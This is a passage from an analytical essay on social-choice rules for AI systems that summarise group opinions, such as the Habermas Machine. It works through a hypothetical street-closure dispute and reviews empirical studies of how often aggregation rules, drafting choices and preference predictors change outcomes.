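For a single recommendation, these studies are evidence against using majority rule as an unstated default, at least when a compromise is available that few people rank last. They are also evidence against adding up ratings without limiting how badly one person can do. In the street example, Borda's method and the Nash product both select S2, and the typical Swiss student would too, so S2 is a reasonable default result if the council wants one text and has only the numbers.

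People differ a good deal over which rule is fair, which weakens the case for copying their views. The two most common rules in the Swiss sample, Borda's method and one that counts almost only last places, together account for just 30 to 40 percent of the students, so a designer who sets $s$ at the median still overrules many of them. Popular rules can also be easy to manipulate. In the 2024 revision of their paper, retitled *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, Ambuehl and Bernheim conclude that principles which make manipulation difficult lead to outcomes that people find unappealing. For example, majority rule gives the street's residents no reason to lie, but most people might not like the outcome it selects.

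The third weakness concerns C. Most of the students let a lone dissenter lose against four others, and C is up against nine others. The fruit puzzle suggests that people would be more protective if they knew that C cannot walk far, but a preference predictor that turns C's comment into a rating of 1 discards that information. The other residents' reasons are lost too. A member of bloc A may just have a taste for quiet streets, while a shopkeeper may give full closure a low rating because of a mistaken belief about lost trade. A default that copies people's sense of fairness therefore has to keep the reasons next to the ratings, so that somebody can see which low ratings reflect a need.

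### From fruit and donations to summaries

The donation could go to only one recipient, so the students and legislators could not choose a proportional result. But a summary can report several views side by side, so someone who thinks S2 is the fairest decision may still want the council to read that six residents prefer full closure.

A summary also describes what people think, so a rule that divides things fairly can produce an inaccurate summary. It may be fair to give the money to an option that all five people rank second, as 61 percent of the students did when the majority was three to two, but it would be false to report that most of the five prefer that option. This problem doesn't arise with fruit or donations, because distributing them makes no claim about what people think.

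The people who made these judgments were also outsiders, like the strangers who rated Waterschoot and colleagues' restaurant recommendations. Their impartiality helps show what people consider fair. But a default rule has to be acceptable to residents who know which side they are on. A shopkeeper who approves of majority rule for five strangers may object when it results in closing the street.

None of these studies asked people to choose between summaries of their own dispute, each labelled with the rule that produced it. Bakker and colleagues' comparison of three rules came fairly close, but participants didn't know which rule was behind which statement, so their ratings reflect their opinions of the texts rather than the rules.

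The missing experiment would start with groups that have a real disagreement and a decision-maker who will read the result. Each member writes an opinion. A system then turns the opinions into four summaries, one under each of the main rules, and adds a plain sentence to each explaining its rule. Members choose which summary should go to the decision-maker. Some groups should see the summaries without labels, to test whether a rule is popular only because its summary is well written. Others should choose a rule before they see any summary, to show how many people change their minds once they know whom it favours. The same people should then go through a second dispute in which some of them move from the majority to the minority. If they pick the same rule again, they have a view about rules that a designer could adopt, but if they switch to whichever rule now helps them, the designer has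 learned only which summary each person wanted.

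## How much the rule decides beside the choices made before it

All four answers to who should choose the rule assume that the choice matters. It does in the street example, but that case is invented, and its ratings lead different rules to select different statements. With real groups, the rules may agree more often. If reasonable rules nearly always select the same statement, or if the drafting affects the result more than the rule does, a council that spends a month debating maximin is debating the wrong step.

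### How often reasonable rules disagree

For decades theorists expected competing rules to disagree often, because they do when a computer generates rankings at random. In 2008, *Behavioural social choice*, by Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues, compared this expectation with real ballots from eight presidential elections of the American Psychological Association, each with five candidates. The researchers applied majority rule, Borda's method and plurality, which counts only first places. With random rankings, all three select the same winner less than half the time. To see how easily chance could change the real results, the researchers drew 10,000 random samples from each election's ballots. In six of the eight elections, the three methods agreed in more than 99 percent of the samples. The main exception was 2005, when they agreed in 2 or 63 percent, depending on how the researchers treated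 candidates a voter had left unranked.

Random rankings are misleading because they describe a population that is exactly tied between all the options, so accidents of sampling decide the winner. Regenwetter and colleagues prove that if the population has no such ties, large samples reproduce the result that each scoring rule would give for the whole population. So if Borda's method and plurality give different results for a whole town, consulting more of its residents makes it more certain that the two results will differ in the sample too.

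Later collections of ballots also show a lot of agreement between counting methods. In *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023) applied five methods to 521 single-winner elections. All five selected the same winner in 85.4 percent, so the choice of method could change the winner in about one election in seven. For the 452 political elections alone, the rate of agreement was 88.1 percent. These figures imply full agreement in only about 47 of the other 69 elections, which were mostly small trade union votes. In a larger collection of about 4,000 elections, which the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy describes in *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, instant-runoff voting and majority rule also agreed in the great majority of cases.

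People notice when the methods produce different winners. In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, Kurt Wright had the most first-choice votes, Bob Kiss won under the city's instant-runoff rule, and Andy Montroll would have beaten either of them head to head. Burlington's voters repealed instant-runoff voting the next year.

There is reason to expect aggregation rules to disagree more in an AI system than in an election. In Calia and colleagues' data, 41.8 percent of voters ranked only one candidate, and if everybody did that, all five methods would always agree. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of incomplete ballots by simulating elections from a large survey of Americans' political views. When every voter in Alaska ranked all four candidates, the instant-runoff winner was on average 36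 percent farther from the middle voter than the majority-rule winner. These gaps were largest in states where opinion was widely spread and evenly balanced, and they mostly disappeared when voters left out candidates whose views were far from their own. A preference predictor scores every draft for every person, so its simulated ballots are always complete, the condition under which the two rules differed most.

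Consultations also tend to have fewer people and more options than elections. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, examined 22,309 polls from a free online voting service. Only 73.6 percent had an option that beat every other by majority, compared with 98.7 to 100 percent in three collections of mainly political elections. The online polls that had such a winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots, which is much closer to a residents' group choosing among 16 drafts. (Some of the polls without a winner probably had ties, which are common in small groups.)

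Most of the agreement between rules seems to arise because one option often beats all the others. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, built thousands of elections with 30 voters and 15 options. Depending on the pair, two of their five rules selected the same winner in 74 to 96 percent of cases. Where no option beat all the others, agreement fell by 27 to 48 percentage points for every pair except one. The rules also agreed much less on the full ranking than on the winner, which matters for a summary that reports several statements in order. However, most of the "voters" were things like daily music charts and Tour de France stages, so the exact figures may not hold for opinions.

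None of these studies includes maximin, which is where a lone dissenter makes the most difference. Suppose each person independently has a 2 percent chance of hating a given statement. The chance that at least one of $n$ people hates it is

$$1 - 0.98^n,$$

which is about 10 percent for five people and 99.8 percent for 300. In a large consultation, then, almost every statement with a high total will have somebody who gives it a very low rating, and maximin will either reject it or find that all the drafts are equally bad. The high agreement between election methods is no reason to expect the utilitarian rule and maximin to agree.

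### Who counts, and which opinions count as the same

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) divides the design of such a system into three sets of decisions: standing (whose views the system includes), measurement (how it identifies those views), and aggregation (how it combines them). Baum argues that designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI, because they must be made before it can consult anybody. Drafting candidate statements doesn't fit neatly under any of the three, since Baum was writing about people's views in general and not about a choice among generated texts.

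The street example shows how these other decisions can affect the result. Each row of the table shows the original case with one change and the same rule.

| Change | Majority | Utilitarian | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | S1 | S2 | S3 |
| C does not comment | S1 | S2 | **S2** |
| Three people from the next road take part | **S2** | **S3** | S3 |
| Nobody drafts S3 | S1 | S2 | **S2** |
| The system reads C's rating of S2 as 6 instead of 1 | S1 | S2 | **S2** |
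| Somebody drafts a better compromise, S4 | S1 | **S4** | **S4** |

The result changes in four of the five cases under maximin, but in only one under majority rule. A council that adopts maximin to protect C therefore depends heavily on C taking part and on the system understanding C correctly. Majority rule is less sensitive to such mistakes, but only because C's opinion had no effect on its result.

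Suppose the three people from the next road, who would get the diverted traffic, also comment, and rate S1 at 0, S2 at 2 and S3 at 10. S2 now beats S1 by seven votes to six and S3 by nine to four, so it wins under majority rule. The totals become 63, 76 and 80, so S3 wins under the utilitarian rule. Letting these three comment and switching from majority rule to the utilitarian rule would each, alone, move the result from S1 to S2, so the two changes are equally bad for bloc A. Yet deciding who may comment can look purely administrative, such as when choosing which houses receive the leaflet.

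Grouping similar opinions is part of measurement. Suppose the council wants a slate of three statements, and any group of at least four people who approve the same statement is guaranteed a place on it. The shopkeepers and C are too few to qualify as two separate groups. They are entitled to a place if the system groups them together because all four would approve "Do not close the street completely", although that statement mentions neither deliveries nor walking. In DeliberationBank, the minorities identified by two reasonable methods overlapped by less than 10 percent, so a system could protect one and miss most of the other.

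Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, try to avoid the problem by giving rights to every possible set of people instead of to groups that software has marked out in advance, as Polis does. Under their standard, which comes from work by the economist Hervé Moulin in the 1980s, each set of people has a veto in proportion to its size. A set $T$ can block a statement if all its members prefer a collection of drafts $S$ to it, and

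$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \epsilon.$$

Here $\mu(S)$ is the share of $S$ among all the drafts the system might produce, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance that makes blocking harder. With no tolerance, 40 percent of the people can block a statement if they all prefer more than 60 percent of the drafts to it. This removes the need to define blocs but makes the result depend on which drafts the system might produce.

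### Which statements exist to be chosen

When S1, S2 and S3 are equally likely drafts, the four residents outside bloc A can block S1 because they all prefer two thirds of the drafts to it. The nine residents who prefer S2 to S3 can block S3. Nobody can block S2, so it wins. If nobody drafts S3, the same four residents prefer only half of the drafts to S1, less than the 60 percent they need to block it. Bloc A prefers half of the drafts to S2 and needs only 40 percent, so it can block S2. The winner changes from S2 to S1, although S3 could not have won under this rule. Borda's method also switches from S2 to S1.

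Near copies matter for the same reason. If a model writes eight versions of S1 and one each of S2 and S3, bloc A can block S2 and S3, and a version of S1 wins. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, ignores exact copies, but Chooi and colleagues object that this can hurt minorities. In their example, a model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins under the Schulze method, while a proportional veto lets any group of more than 1 percent block it. Both methods therefore give some power to whoever controls the drafting, and Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find the source of the drafts broadly acceptable.

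They also ask whether 16 drafts, the number in the Habermas Machine, are enough. To have a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of including a statement that nobody can block, a system needs about

$$m = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

drafts. For 95 percent certainty, 16 drafts correspond to a tolerance of about 0.19, so a group that should be able to block a statement by preferring 60 percent of the drafts would have to prefer 79 percent. Recognizing the right draft is harder than producing it and takes a number of drafts on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$. For a tolerance of 0.1, their algorithm's formal guarantee requires nearly 11,000. That is a worst case, and in their simulations 20 drafts and 20 voters were usually plenty. The number doesn't depend on how many people the system serves.

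Tessler, Evans and colleagues make a similar point, without the mathematics, that people can feel badly represented by an honestly counted election if no candidate speaks for them. They say that generation and prediction must be fair as well as aggregation, and that the drafts should on average reflect the group's mix of opinions. The Habermas Machine had no mechanism for this beyond rejecting exact duplicates.

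Better drafting can also make the choice of rule matter less. Suppose S4 combines the delivery slot with a permit for residents who cannot walk far, and bloc A and the shopkeepers rate it 7 while C rates it 8. Its total is 71, one more than S2's, and its lowest rating is 7, so the utilitarian rule and maximin now both select S4, though majority rule still selects S1. A council with an hour to spare may do more for C by asking for another 20 drafts than by arguing about totals and minimums, provided at least one person or model has identified what C needs.

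### Whose preferences the system predicts well

A system with fair drafts can still predict people's preferences wrongly. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say a preference predictor should be equally accurate for everyone and reasonably accurate for each person. They warn that language models may do worse with people who write in non-standard English or in another language. The Habermas Machine's small predictor, trained on participants' own rankings, did better than a much larger general-purpose model, so switching to a larger and newer model won't necessarily help.

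Under the utilitarian rule, random errors partly cancel out, but errors in the same direction add up. Suppose the three shopkeepers write in a second language, and the predictor underestimates each one's liking for S2 by 2.5 points. S2's total falls by 7.5, from 70 to 62.5, and S1 wins with 63. An official who checked the predictor's average error across the whole town would probably not notice this bias.

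A system can reduce such mistakes by keeping track of how unsure it is, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest. Say the predictor thinks there is a 60 percent chance that C would rate S2 at 7 and a 40 percent chance that C would rate it at 1. If the system uses only the likelier value, S2's lowest rating is 7 and it wins under maximin. If it averages the lowest rating over both possibilities, S2 gets

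$$0.6 \times 7 + 0.4 \times 1 = 4.6,$$

and S3 wins with 5. Better still, the system could ask C. Tessler, Evans and colleagues also propose showing people their predicted ratings so that they can correct them, which would be easy on a street of ten and much harder with thousands of participants.

### What removing the election tells us

Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that in ablation tests, which remove parts of a system, the Habermas Machine's simulated election contributed most to groups' endorsement. But the simulated election combines the preference predictor with the Schulze method, so removing it leaves the system with drafts and no informed way to choose among them.

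Write $Q(g, p, r)$ for a group's endorsement of the result when the system uses drafting model $g$, predictor $p$ and rule $r$. The ablation estimates

$$Q(g, p, \text{Schulze}) - Q(g, \text{no election}),$$

whereas the effect of choosing the Schulze method over another rule $r'$ is

$$Q(g, p, \text{Schulze}) - Q(g, p, r').$$

The first difference could be large and the second zero if the predictor could tell good drafts from bad ones and any sensible rule then picked one of the good ones. Bakker and colleagues compared three welfare functions and did not find the differences they expected, which is compatible with this.

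To measure the second difference, a researcher has to keep the drafts and predicted ratings the same and change only the rule. The first stage needs no participants, because the researcher can run each rule on saved drafts and ratings and count how often the winners differ. When they do, the group should see both winning statements, unlabelled and in random order, and rate how well each represents them. The researcher should report the minority's ratings separately, since an average could hide the ratings of the people whom the rules treat differently.

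A fuller version would have participants rate all 16 drafts themselves. The researcher could then apply each rule to both the real and the predicted ratings, and see whether switching ratings changes the winner more often than switching rules. Repeating the drafting several times with the same opinions would show how often new drafts change the winner. New drafts always differ in wording, so independent readers would have to judge whether two winners take different positions.

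Chooi and colleagues ran something close to the first stage with simulated voters. For each of six political topics, a language model played 100 people with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each, and ranked all the statements from each person's point of view. The researchers then applied five rules to the same random selections of 20 voters and 20 statements. They scored each winner by the smallest tolerance $\epsilon$ at which no group among the full 100 could block it, so a lower score is better.

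| Rule | Abortion | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional veto | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Borda | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Schulze | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| Instant runoff | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Plurality | 0.087 | 0.013 |
| Random statement | 0.061 | 0.007 |

The rule mattered much more for abortion than for trust in institutions, and plurality did worse than a random choice on all six topics. The differences among the better rules were small. The proportional veto was bound to do well because the score measures what that rule is designed to achieve. The scores also don't measure how often the rules selected different statements. Simulated people may disagree more neatly than real ones.

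In the same study, who wrote the statement sometimes mattered more. When the researchers gave a language model the 20 statements about abortion and asked it to write a common one, the result scored 0.006 for the general population but 0.231 for a population of only conservatives, which was worse than a random statement. Giving the model a description of the voters instead of their statements lowered the second score to 0.107. When the researchers used the proportional veto to select from the statements written for the same conservative voters, the result scored 0.001. The model both wrote and chose its text, so the comparison doesn't separate those two steps. But the gap is about 20 times the one between the Schulze method and the proportional veto in the general population, and a designer who compared only voting rules would have missed it.

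### What a rating leaves out

Even perfectly predicted ratings leave out people's reasons. *Beyond Majority*, an MIT thesis, argues that majority votes and averages oversimplify disagreement because they can ignore whether people differ in their preferences, uncertainty or reasoning.

In the street example, suppose the shopkeepers rate S1 at 1 because they believe vans could no longer reach them, while the council already plans a loading bay around the corner. If they knew this, they might rate S1 at 8, which would raise its total from 63 to 84, and the utilitarian rule would select it over S2. The useful response is to tell them about the loading bay, which no aggregation rule can do. C's low rating is different because no new information will make walking easier.

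The thesis's experiments show how hard it is to use this extra structure. In one, language models played different groups of survey respondents and searched for a rewording of a policy that more of them would accept. The chosen rewording raised agreement among the simulated respondents, but the simulation had matched real opinion poorly, so the thesis treats the result as a way to screen ideas, not as a forecast. In another, each language model answer kept a share of its votes based on its certainty and passed the rest to answers with similar reasoning. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the result was mostly the same as a majority vote. On questions with several correct answers, a version that handled each option separately improved the score by 1.9 to 6.3 points. Certainty predicted the right answer more reliably than similarity of reasoning did.

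Weighing reasons also gives power to whoever judges them. Under majority rule, a resident who just likes quiet streets has the same single vote as a neighbour who can cite traffic studies. A system that gave more weight to well-argued comments would favour people with time and education, and could mistake fluent writing for a strong case. That is a good argument for keeping reasons out of the vote count, but reasons can still influence the drafts. The Habermas Machine partly works this way, since only its selection step reduces opinions to rankings. C's sentence about walking can lead to a draft that includes a permit, even if C's rating is too weak to decide which draft wins.
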